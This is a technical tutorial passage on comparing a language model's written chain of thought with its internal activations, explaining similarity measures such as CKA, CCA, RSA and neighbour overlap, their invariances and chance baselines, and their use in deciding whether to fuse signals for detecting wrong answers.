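# Comparing a Language Model's Written Reasoning with Its Activations: Similarity Measures and Their Use in Combining Signals

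## What is compared: written reasoning, activations and matched examples

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Given a question, many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or written reasoning, before they answer. As it writes, the model also computes long lists of numbers called activations, which users never see. The text and the activations are two records of the same process, and researchers can use several measures to compare how similar such records are. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples.

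Someone who wants to know whether a model's answer is wrong can examine its written reasoning, its activations, or both. Combining the two (fusion) might catch more errors if they differ, but there seems little point if they are near-duplicates. A similarity score may be a quick way to predict whether fusion will help. That depends partly on what goes into the score, much of which an analyst decides before computing anything.

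### One question and its two records

Suppose someone asks a model how many books are left when a shelf holds 3 boxes of 5 books and a visitor borrows 4 books. The model writes "3 × 5 = 15, and 15 − 4 = 11" and answers 11. It processes this text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) describes the result for one generated text as a block of L × T × D numbers, where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of each vector. Each vector draws only on the tokens up to and including its own position, so the vectors at the first "15" draw on the question and "3 × 5 = 15", while those at the last token draw on the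 question and the whole solution.

Each record of the same content is a view. The written reasoning is one view of how the model handled the question about the books, and the activations at a given layer are another. The two can differ, if only because the text keeps just the token that the model wrote at each position, while the activations also reflect the alternatives to which it gave some probability. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to assume the two agree. For example, if the text contains "3 × 5 = 15", they assume that the model computed this and will build on it.

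### From records to tables

Similarity measures work on tables of numbers called representation matrices, which have one row per example and one column per feature. The number of columns is the matrix's width. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) starts from two such matrices, X with n rows and p₁ columns and Y with n rows and p₂ columns. The widths may differ, but corresponding rows of X and Y must come from the same example, such as the same question. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls such data paired.

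The analyst first chooses a layer of activations. Each token has its own vector there, so a forty-token solution has forty vectors, and pooling reduces them to one. Yuan and colleagues keep the last token's vector. Wang and colleagues compare this with averaging over all generated tokens, and the average worked better in their tests. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, excludes special tokens (markers that carry no ordinary text) from the average. In models that read from left to right, it also excludes the first position, because earlier work had found a few disproportionately large activations there, and a vector that large can dominate the average.

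The choice of layer is seldom neutral either. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, read layers 23 and 24 of their models because detectors of wrong answers did best there, and Yuan and colleagues picked their layer in a similar way. This is sensible for building a detector, but a similarity score computed at a layer selected for its usefulness may not hold for the model's other layers.

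Written reasoning needs a text encoder, a procedure or model that turns text into a vector. Yuan and colleagues use a very simple one, TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to the rare ones. A neural encoder can register more, but its vectors depend on how it was trained. *SemCoT* (2025) points out that ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, so the distance between two of their embeddings may be a poor measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It therefore uses a separate sentence encoder, trained on matched and mismatched pairs to place the matched ones close together. Encoding text also takes extra computation. As *HSRM* (2026) describes, a verifier that works from text must split the finished solution into tokens again and run all of them through another model, whereas the generating model has already computed its activations.

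If the model that wrote the reasoning also encodes it, the similarity score does not measure the gap between what the model wrote and what it computed, because the text is then represented by the model's own activations. In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency in Large Language Models*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the chain of thought at connectives such as "therefore" and "because" and embed each piece with the model that produced the answer. If an analyst instead feeds the question and the finished reasoning back into the same model and reads the same layer with the same pooling, the model recomputes the vectors it had while writing, apart from rounding, and the similarity is 1 whatever the text contains. Any lower score under this design reflects the omitted question, the cutting into pieces or a different layer.

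An outside encoder removes that circularity but can miss patterns that appear when a model embeds its own text. Wang and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think, each embed both its own text and the other's. When a model embedded its own text, the similarity to a fixed set of reference data moved through distinct phases as the text went on. The phases disappeared when the other model embedded the same text. A similarity score between activations and text therefore always depends on which encoder represents the text.

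The remaining choice is granularity, the unit that each row represents. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) gives each token a row and stacks the vectors from all its texts into one matrix, at 11 measuring points in every layer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) also gives each token a row, but it builds and scores a separate matrix for each query, then averages the scores over 100 queries. The single matrix therefore includes differences between texts, while each per-query matrix contains only differences between tokens within that query.

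Using one row per token is convenient when both views come from the same sequence of tokens. A separate text encoder usually splits text differently, which is a reason to use larger units, such as a reasoning step or a whole answer. Rows for these larger units can still be misaligned. Subhnil and colleagues cut reasoning at blank lines, merge the pieces until each step has at least 400 tokens, and read the activations at one position per step. In about half of their reasoning texts, the position they read for the final step lies in an earlier one. This does not necessarily affect their detectors, but pairing those vectors with an encoding of the final step's text would mean comparing different parts of the reasoning. Song and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a mismatch in both semantics and granularity.

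### Comparing relations between examples

Two matched matrices can't be compared column by column when one holds text embeddings and the other holds activations, because column 1 of a text encoder has no counterpart in the language model, and the widths will probably differ anyway. Two language models have much the same problem. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) adds that separately trained networks may carry out the same computation in a reordered or rotated set of coordinates. Columns do correspond when both matrices come from the same layer of one model, as in *The System Prompt Illusion*, where only the instructions ahead of the query change.

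Kornblith and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing examples within each view before comparing the views. In an invented case with three questions, one asks for the capital of Peru and the other two are sums, one about books and one about coins. The activations have two columns and the text encoding has three.

| Question | Activations | Activations, centred | Text encoding, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
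| Capital of Peru | (5, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| Books on a shelf | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (1, −0.6, −0.8) |
| Coins in a jar | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.6, −0.8) |

Centring subtracts from each column its average over the examples, which is 3 for both columns of the activations. The inner product of two rows, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, shows why this matters. In the raw activations it is 22 for Peru and the books, 16 for Peru and the coins, and 12 for the two sums, so the two sums look like the least similar pair. An offset shared by every row inflates all three values. After centring they are −2, −2 and 0, and the two sums are the most similar pair.

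The table of inner products between all pairs of examples is the Gram matrix. For a centred matrix X it is XXᵀ, and the entry in row i and column j is the inner product of examples i and j. Some analysts centre the columns first, while others form the Gram matrix and then centre its rows and columns; the result is the same. With n examples it always measures n × n, however wide the representation was. In the invented case both views give

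| | Peru | Books | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peru** | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| **Books** | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Coins** | −2 | 0 | 2 |

although their columns do not line up: the second column of the activations comes first in the text encoding, and the first column of the activations is spread over the other two. The text encoding is the activation matrix rotated into three dimensions, and rotation leaves inner products alone. CKA compares two centred Gram matrices and would return 1 here. Neighbour overlap, another common measure, asks only whether each example has the same nearest neighbours in both views.

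### Arrangement, information and errors

A high score means that the examples are arranged similarly in both views. Researchers often call this representational alignment, which Muttenthaler and colleagues define as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Alignment in this sense is unrelated to whether a model acts in accordance with human values, so two views of a harmful model could have a CKA of 1.

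To test the separate question of whether two views carry the same information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Yuan and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies the activation vector h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. They measure the probe's quality by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, where guessing scores 0.5. Their probe reaches 0.79 (interval 0.63 to 0.84) on activations from the first reasoning step, while a classifier on the words of that step reaches 0.59. They conclude that the signal is invisible in the text.

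That conclusion depends on a weak text classifier, since weighted word counts cannot check a multiplication. Subhnil and colleagues used a stronger one, with eleven features such as how often the reasoning includes verification or backtracking and where the final answer appears. It scored 0.78 for their smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. The differences were below the 0.05 margin they had set beforehand. Their detectors cover whole solutions by other models, so the gaps in the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, a claim that information is missing from the text should specify the method that failed to find it.

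In a strict sense nothing is missing. For a fixed model, the question and the written tokens together determine every activation, so anyone with the model and enough computing power could recover the one from the other. What differs is how much a limited reader can extract. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build on a definition that makes this explicit. Choose a family V of predictors, for instance all linear ones, and let H(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any of them achieves when predicting Y from Z. The usable information that Z adds to W is then

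H(Y | W) − H(Y | Z, W).

Y denotes the event that the answer is wrong, W the encoded text and Z the activations. Someone considering fusion would like to know whether W and Z each carry information about Y that the other lacks. If they do, the two views are complementary.

Two views can arrange examples differently yet carry the same usable information. Multiplying one column of a matrix by a hundred loses nothing, since a linear reader can divide by a hundred, but distances between examples then depend almost wholly on that column. Two views can also arrange examples similarly yet carry different usable information. They may agree on a thousand columns about the topic of the question and differ in one column, which marks wrong answers in only one of the views. Their similarity will be close to 1, but only that view will support an error detector. *What Representational Similarity Measures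 Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain this second case. It shows that several popular measures amount to an average, over many possible targets, of how similarly linear readers decode the two views, so the average can be high even when the readers' results differ on the one target that matters.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two views are fully equivalent, meaning each can reconstruct the other within the chosen family, they are equally useful for every task that the input determines. The reverse does not hold, and in 12,459 comparisons between layers of image-recognition networks, layers with low similarity were often equally useful. The study tested no transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so it is unclear how well the pattern carries over to them.

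Neither of the previous answers determines whether detectors built on the two views make the same errors. Two detectors can use the same information and still fail on different questions because one was trained less well. Song and colleagues report that, for Qwen2.5-7B, a detector based on internal states scored 79 on a benchmark of factual questions and 70 on school mathematics (AUROC × 100), while one based on written reasoning scored 64 and 77. These scores suggest that the detectors have different weaknesses, but averages over a benchmark don't show which answers each detector got wrong.

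Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It takes the share of cases on which two deciders are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent, and divides by one minus that expected share (Cohen's kappa). Two detectors that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of cases by chance. If they agree on 84%, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The measure needs care when one detector is much better than the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that a mismatch in accuracy limits the values it can take. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, it cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the better detector fails only where the worse one also fails.

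## Theory: what each similarity measure computes and ignores

CKA and competing measures can give very different scores to the same two matrices because each ignores different features of the data. An example small enough to work by hand shows most of the differences. Suppose a model has given four answers. Its activations have two columns, one for the question's subject (1 for arithmetic, −1 for geography) and one for whether the answer is right (1) or wrong (−1). The encoding of its written reasoning has one column, containing only the subject.

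| Answer | Activations: subject | Activations: correctness | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong sum | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right capital | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong capital | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every column in this example already averages zero, so centring does not change the values. Real activations are never this tidy, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands of columns.

### Linear CKA, step by step

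X holds the activations and Y the text scores. In the Gram matrix XXᵀ, each answer has an inner product of 2 with itself, −2 with the answer that differs from it in both subject and correctness, and 0 with the other two. In YYᵀ, two answers on the same subject have an inner product of 1, and two on different subjects have −1. We compare the matrices by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. The four diagonal entries contribute 2 × 1 each. The two pairs of answers that differ in both respects each appear twice, so they fill four entries, which contribute (−2) × (−1) each, for a total of 16.

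Kornblith and colleagues point out that a different route leads to the same number. Take the inner product of every column of Y with every column of X, square each one, and add them up. The text score has an inner product of 4 with the subject column and 0 with the correctness column, and 4² + 0² is 16 again. In general,

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖ ‖² is the sum of all its squared entries. The left side is a sum over pairs of examples (i, j) of the products XᵢₐXⱼₐYᵢᵦYⱼᵦ, taken over all columns a of X and b of Y. Summing over the examples before the columns turns it into the right side. Comparing how two views relate their examples is therefore the same calculation as comparing their columns, and an analyst can use whichever side has the smaller matrices.

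For centred columns, dividing the total by (n − 1)², where n is the number of examples, gives the sum of the squared covariances between the columns of X and those of Y. This is the simplest case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

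where K and L are the Gram matrices of the two views and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that centres them (1 is a column of ones). In the example it is 16/9, or about 1.78.

With ordinary inner products, an HSIC of zero means only that no column of one view covaries with any column of the other, and the two views can still be dependent. Suppose the text score were instead 1 for the right sum and the wrong capital and −1 for the other two answers. The score would then be the product of the two activation columns, so the activations would determine it completely, but it would have no covariance with either column and HSIC would be 0. Kornblith and colleagues add that HSIC does not estimate mutual information (the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), even for kernels where zero does imply independence.

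HSIC also depends on units. Doubling every text score would quadruple it without changing how the answers are arranged. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by what each view scores against itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

For linear CKA this comes to ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which in the example is 16 / (√32 × 4), or 0.71. The score is at least 0 because its numerator is a sum of squares, and at most 1 because it is a cosine. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

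The division makes CKA harder to estimate. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the right value on average. An unbiased estimator does exist for the squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, which skips the division.

### Shared variation and shared information

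Multiplying the subject column of the activations by 10 raises its inner product with the text score to 40, and CKA becomes 1600 / (400.02 × 4), which rounds to 1.00. Multiplying the correctness column by 10 instead leaves the numerator at 16, and CKA falls to 16 / (400.02 × 4), or 0.01.

A linear probe recovers the text score perfectly in all three versions, with a weight of 1 or 0.1 on the subject column and 0 on the correctness column. The similarity score varies across almost its whole range, even though a linear probe can recover the same information from each version.

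Kornblith and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this. Split each view into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation across the examples. Let uᵢ be the patterns in X and vⱼ those in Y, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their sizes, which are proportional to the variance each explains. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights each match between two patterns by the variance of both. In the example, the text has one pattern, identical to the subject column, so the formula reduces to λₛ / √(λₛ² + λ꜀²), where λₛ and λ꜀ are the sizes of the subject and correctness columns. Both sizes are 4 at first, and stretching a column by a factor of 10 raises its size to 400. CKA measures how closely the dominant variation in one view matches the dominant variation in the other.

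In the version that scores 1.00, an error detector could work only from the activations, as in the earlier case of two views that differ in a single column. In the version that scores 0.01, the text adds no information beyond what the activations contain, even though the low score makes the two views look unrelated.

### Other kernels and the bandwidth

The inner product is one way to express how similar two examples are, and CKA also works with others, called kernels. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

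k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical examples and falls with distance, to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. With a small bandwidth σ, the score therefore depends mostly on close neighbours, while a large σ also includes differences between distant examples.

Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples in each view. Because σ then scales with the distances, multiplying a whole view by a constant doesn't change the score. In most of their experiments, the RBF and linear versions gave similar results.

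Linear and RBF CKA can disagree. When the text score is the product of the two activation columns, linear CKA is 0, but RBF CKA is 0.17 with σ at the median distance and 0.47 with σ at half that distance. For the original text score, RBF CKA is 0.70 and 0.62 at the same two bandwidths. RBF CKA can detect relations that no linear readout could use, but its value depends on the choice of σ.

When the bandwidth σ is very large, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ², centring removes the constant, and the score approaches linear CKA. When σ is very small, each example resembles only itself. If neither view contains duplicates, both Gram matrices then approach the identity matrix and the score approaches 1, whatever the data. An RBF score computed with a narrow bandwidth is therefore hard to interpret without a chance score for comparison.

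### Fitting one view to the other

Linear regression predicts each column of one view from all the columns of the other and reports R², the share of the variance explained. R² depends on which view is being predicted. In the example, the activations explain all of the variance in the text score, but the text score explains only half of the variance in the activations, because it predicts the subject column perfectly and the correctness column not at all. Much like CKA, this second figure changes to 0.99 if the subject column is stretched and to 0.01 if the correctness column is stretched. The activations still explain all of the variance in the text score in both cases.

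Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both views alike. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns in X and a weighted sum of the columns in Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then for another pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on until the narrower view runs out of columns. The score is the average of these correlations, ρᵢ, or of their squares. The squared version uses the same matches between patterns as CKA but without the variances:

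Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁,

where p₁ is the smaller width. With one text column there is one correlation, and it equals 1 in all three versions of the example, since CCA can undo any stretching through its weights.

Counting every direction equally makes CCA sensitive to noise in directions with hardly any variance. Two variants try to limit this:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only enough principal components of each view to explain a fixed share of its variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on those. The cut can remove exactly what the views have in common. When the correctness column is 10 times larger, it holds 400/404 of the variance, or 99.01%, so a 99% threshold discards the subject column and the score drops from 1 to 0.
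- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but takes a weighted average. In Kornblith and colleagues' version, the weight of a correlation is the sum of the absolute inner products between its weighted sum and the original columns of X. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) follows the inventors' code instead and adds up the absolute values of the weighted sum over the examples. PWCCA scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

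Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations in their version of PWCCA gives exactly the R² of linear regression.

The Procrustes distance allows less freedom than any of these. It rotates and reflects one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other and reports the gap that remains:

min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q.

If X and Y have different widths, analysts pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. The squared gap equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of those singular values. Because the gap depends on overall size, analysts often scale each matrix to length 1 first. The gap then ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41), and the three versions of the example give 0.77, 0.10 and 1.34.

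### Distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, tabulates the distances between all pairs of examples in each view and then correlates the two tables. CKA came from machine learning, and researchers in the two fields have tended to treat the methods as distinct. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that they give the same result when RSA includes centring and compares its tables by their cosine.

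He leaves out the algebra, but it is short. The squared distance between examples i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant along column j, so centring removes both, leaving −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 appears in both views and cancels in the cosine. The same argument applies to the RBF kernel, where D = 2 − 2k, which levels off at 2 for examples that are far apart.

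Centring changes the scores considerably. Without it, RSA gives 0.87 for the four answers, compared with 0.71 for CKA. When the correctness column is stretched, uncentred RSA gives 0.51 and CKA gives 0.01. Distances are never negative, so two tables of them tend to have a positive cosine even if they are unrelated. Williams shows this with three points in a plane, for which uncentred RSA cannot fall below 1/3. For example, three items at positions 1, −1 and 0 in one view and 1, 1 and −2 in the other have a CKA of 0 and an uncentred RSA of exactly 1/3. He does not go as far as recommending that everyone centre, and says the question needs more research.

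His proof also does not cover a common form of RSA, which ranks the distances and correlates the ranks (Spearman correlation). In the example this form gives 0.50, so the "RSA" reported in a study may be 0.87, 0.71 or 0.50 for the same data, depending on the form used.

Neighbour overlap discards still more. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used it to compare models of images with models of text. For each example i, let N(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in a view. The score is

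(1/nk) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|,

the average share of neighbours that the two views have in common. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, two views can have a perfect score although every distance differs.

With k = 1 and the subject column stretched, each answer's nearest neighbour in both views is the other answer on the same subject, so the overlap is 1. When the correctness column is stretched instead, the nearest neighbour in the activations is an answer on the other subject, so the overlap is 0. In the original version, each answer has two equally near neighbours in the activations, so the overlap could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on how the software breaks ties. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) specifies a fixed tie-breaking rule for this reason. The overlap also depends on k. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it approaches 1 trivially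 as k approaches the size of the whole set, since every example is then a neighbour of every other.

Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is a compromise between CKA and neighbour overlap. It compares inner products as CKA does, but only for pairs of examples that are neighbours in both views. The denominator uses each view's own neighbours, so pairs that are close in only one view lower the score. When k, the number of neighbours, is as large as possible, CKNNA includes every pair of different examples and equals CKA without the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices.

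### What leaves each score unchanged

The measures differ in which changes to a view they ignore. In the table, rotation includes reflecting and reordering the columns. Uniform scaling multiplies a whole view by one positive constant. An invertible linear map can also stretch or mix the columns in any reversible way. The table's last column gives the scores for the original example, for the example with the subject column multiplied by 10, and for the example with the correctness column multiplied by 10.

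| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.71, 1.00, 0.01 |
| RBF CKA (σ = median distance) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.70, 1.00, 0.01 |
| Regression, text from activations | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged for activations only | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Regression, activations from text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged for text only | 0.50, 0.99, 0.01 |
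| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the same components survive | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| PWCCA (Kornblith's weights) | Changes | Unchanged | Changes | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | Unchanged | Unchanged only after scaling to length 1 | Changes | 0.77, 0.10, 1.34 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, ranked) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.50, 0.87, 0.00 |
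| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | tie, 1.00, 0.00 |
| CKNNA (k = 1) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | tie, 1.00, 0.00 |

PWCCA stays at 1 only because the text has a single column, which leaves nothing to weight. The entry for RSA assumes Euclidean distance. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between two vectors. That calculation subtracts each vector's mean across its columns, and a rotation can change that mean and therefore the distance.

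CCA seems to be the right measure for anyone interested in information, because it gives 1 whenever the activations contain the text score, however faintly. Kornblith and colleagues also present an argument for it from earlier work. If a layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, transforming the activations by an invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Since this transformation doesn't affect what the network does, it arguably shouldn't affect the score.

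A similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations whose rows are linearly independent, which is possible only when the width is at least the number of examples. Kornblith and colleagues prove this as follows. Let X and Y be two such representations, each with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n. We can add p − n rows to each so that the enlarged matrices X′ and Y′ are square and invertible. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is also invertible, and XA = Y, so the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third representation Z.

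With 1,000 answers and activations 4,096 columns wide, replacing the activations with random numbers would not change the CCA result. Centring removes one dimension, so the failure begins at n − 1 columns rather than n. With four answers, for example, some weighted sum of three independent columns will match any centred text score exactly.

Linear probes have the same weakness, since a probe on wide activations can fit any labels it trains on. Researchers therefore test the probe on answers left out of its training. CCA usually lacks this check, because researchers fit its weights and measure its correlations on the same examples.

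The theorem also applies to any measure that ignores both rotation and the scale of individual columns. Every invertible linear map consists of a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation, so such a measure ignores all invertible linear maps. Mutual information ignores even more, because no invertible transformation changes it, linear or nonlinear. In a network whose layers are all invertible, it is the same for every pair of layers.

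Kornblith and colleagues also think a similarity measure should take scale into account. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different starting points develop similar high-variance components. A measure that ignores scale, like CCA, gives two networks that match only in their high-variance components the same score as two that match only in their low-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA identified corresponding layers of separately trained image networks far more reliably than CCA did.

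These are good reasons to prefer CKA for deciding whether two networks have learned similar things. They matter less for fusion, where a low-variance direction that marks wrong answers may be more useful than everything else in the activations. But low-variance directions are also harder for a detector to learn from a limited number of labelled answers, so a measure that ignores scale altogether would overrate them.

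### Similarity as agreement between readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams connect these measures to what a linear reader can extract. Let z be a target with one number per example, such as 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the view X, they choose the weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term is large when the readout Xw agrees with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines what it penalises. The solution is w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, and the readout is proportional to XXᵀz, the Gram matrix times the target.

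A reader of Y likewise produces a multiple of YYᵀz, so the inner product of the two readouts is proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. The average of zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz over many targets z whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1 is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which is the numerator of linear CKA. The usual normalisation then gives CKA.

Setting G to the view's covariance matrix penalizes the size of the readout instead of the size of the weights. For two views of equal width, the resulting measure is the average squared correlation from CCA. Mixing the two penalties corresponds to ridge regression, a common way to train linear predictors. CKA and CCA are therefore the two extremes of this mixture, and an ordinary probe with a moderate weight penalty lies between them.

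This explains the score of 0.01 in the example. When the correctness column is 10 times larger, the readout from the activations is 400z for a target that matches correctness and only 4z for one that matches subject. The readout from the text is 4z for subject and zero for correctness. The two views agree on subject, but the average also includes the much larger correctness readout, on which they differ.

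Harvey and colleagues prove that, for suitably normalised views, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average gap between readouts. A small average gap guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is confined to a few dimensions. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test, and two views that fail it may still support linear readouts almost equally well.

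This interpretation requires centred columns and linear readers with a quadratic penalty, and it describes only the examples at hand, without testing the readers on new ones. The assumption about targets matters most for error detection. It treats the entries of z as uncorrelated with equal variance, so the average covers every possible labelling of the examples, and a meaningless labelling counts as much as one that marks wrong answers. Actual errors are unlikely to fit this assumption. If a model tends to fail on similar questions, the entries of z for those questions are correlated, and the average becomes a weighted version of tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) that can differ considerably from CKA.

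Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst targets instead of the average. The worst case is of limited use here because a constant target gives 0 for any centred views, so the minimum is never above 0.

Researchers with a specific hypothesis could also fix the target in advance. This works well in the example. With subject as the target, the cosine between the two readouts is 1 in all three versions. With correctness as the target, the inner product is 0 in all three because the text has no readout. But using correctness as the target requires knowing which answers are wrong, and an analyst with those labels could train a combined detector and test it directly.

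## Tests on random data: how much similarity arises by chance

Two tables of random numbers, each with 500 rows, would have a linear CKA of about 0.73 if one had 768 columns and the other 4,096. A comparison of written reasoning with activations has these dimensions when it uses 500 examples, a text encoder 768 columns wide and activations 4,096 columns wide, so a score that looks like strong agreement could arise by chance. To interpret a similarity score, an analyst therefore needs its chance score, the value the measure gives when the rows of the two views do not correspond.

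### Why unrelated views score above zero

Suppose X has n rows and d₁ columns, Y has n rows and d₂ columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared inner products between the columns of X and those of Y. Each inner product is a sum of n random terms that tend to cancel, so it averages 0. Its square averages n, and because squares are never negative, they add up across pairs of columns. There are d₁d₂ pairs, so the numerator averages nd₁d₂.

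The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ times ‖YᵀY‖. Each column of X has an inner product of about n with itself, so the d₁ columns contribute about n² each to ‖XᵀX‖². The roughly d₁² pairs of different columns contribute about n each. The total is nd₁(n + d₁), and the same reasoning gives nd₂(n + d₂) for Y. Hence

CKA ≈ nd₁d₂ / √(nd₁(n + d₁) × nd₂(n + d₂)) = √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))).

With 500 examples and widths of 768 and 4,096, the formula gives √(0.606 × 0.891), or 0.73. Centring replaces n with n − 1, which barely changes the result at these sizes.

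Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect with 1,024 examples. They kept one random matrix at 1,024 columns and widened another from 10 columns to 250,000. CKA rose as the second matrix widened, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula.

Comparing scores between models is risky because the chance score rises with the width of the activations. If an analyst compares the same 768-wide text encoding with three language models on 500 examples, the chance score is 0.64 for activations 1,024 columns wide, 0.73 for 4,096 and 0.76 for 8,192. Wider models would seem to match their written reasoning better even if the text were random.

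Width also inflates the score of views that are related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić construct two views of equal width that share part of their content. The true CKA, computed from unlimited examples, is the same at every width, but they prove that the CKA measured from a fixed number of examples approaches 1 as the views get wider. With a true CKA of 0.25 and 500 examples, the measured CKA is about 0.70 at a width of 768 and 0.92 at 4,096.

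### Activations that vary in few directions

Real activations may inflate less than random tables of the same width, because their columns are correlated and a few directions can hold most of the variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure this with the participation ratio,

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the sizes of the principal components. If m components are equally large and the rest are zero, γ is m. If one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1, γ is only about 4, although the view has 101 columns.

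The participation ratios of the two views determine the average chance score. Averaging the centred YYᵀ over every possible reordering of the rows removes all differences between one pair of examples and another, leaving a multiple of the centring matrix H. The average CKA over all reorderings is therefore exactly

√(γ_X γ_Y) / (n − 1),

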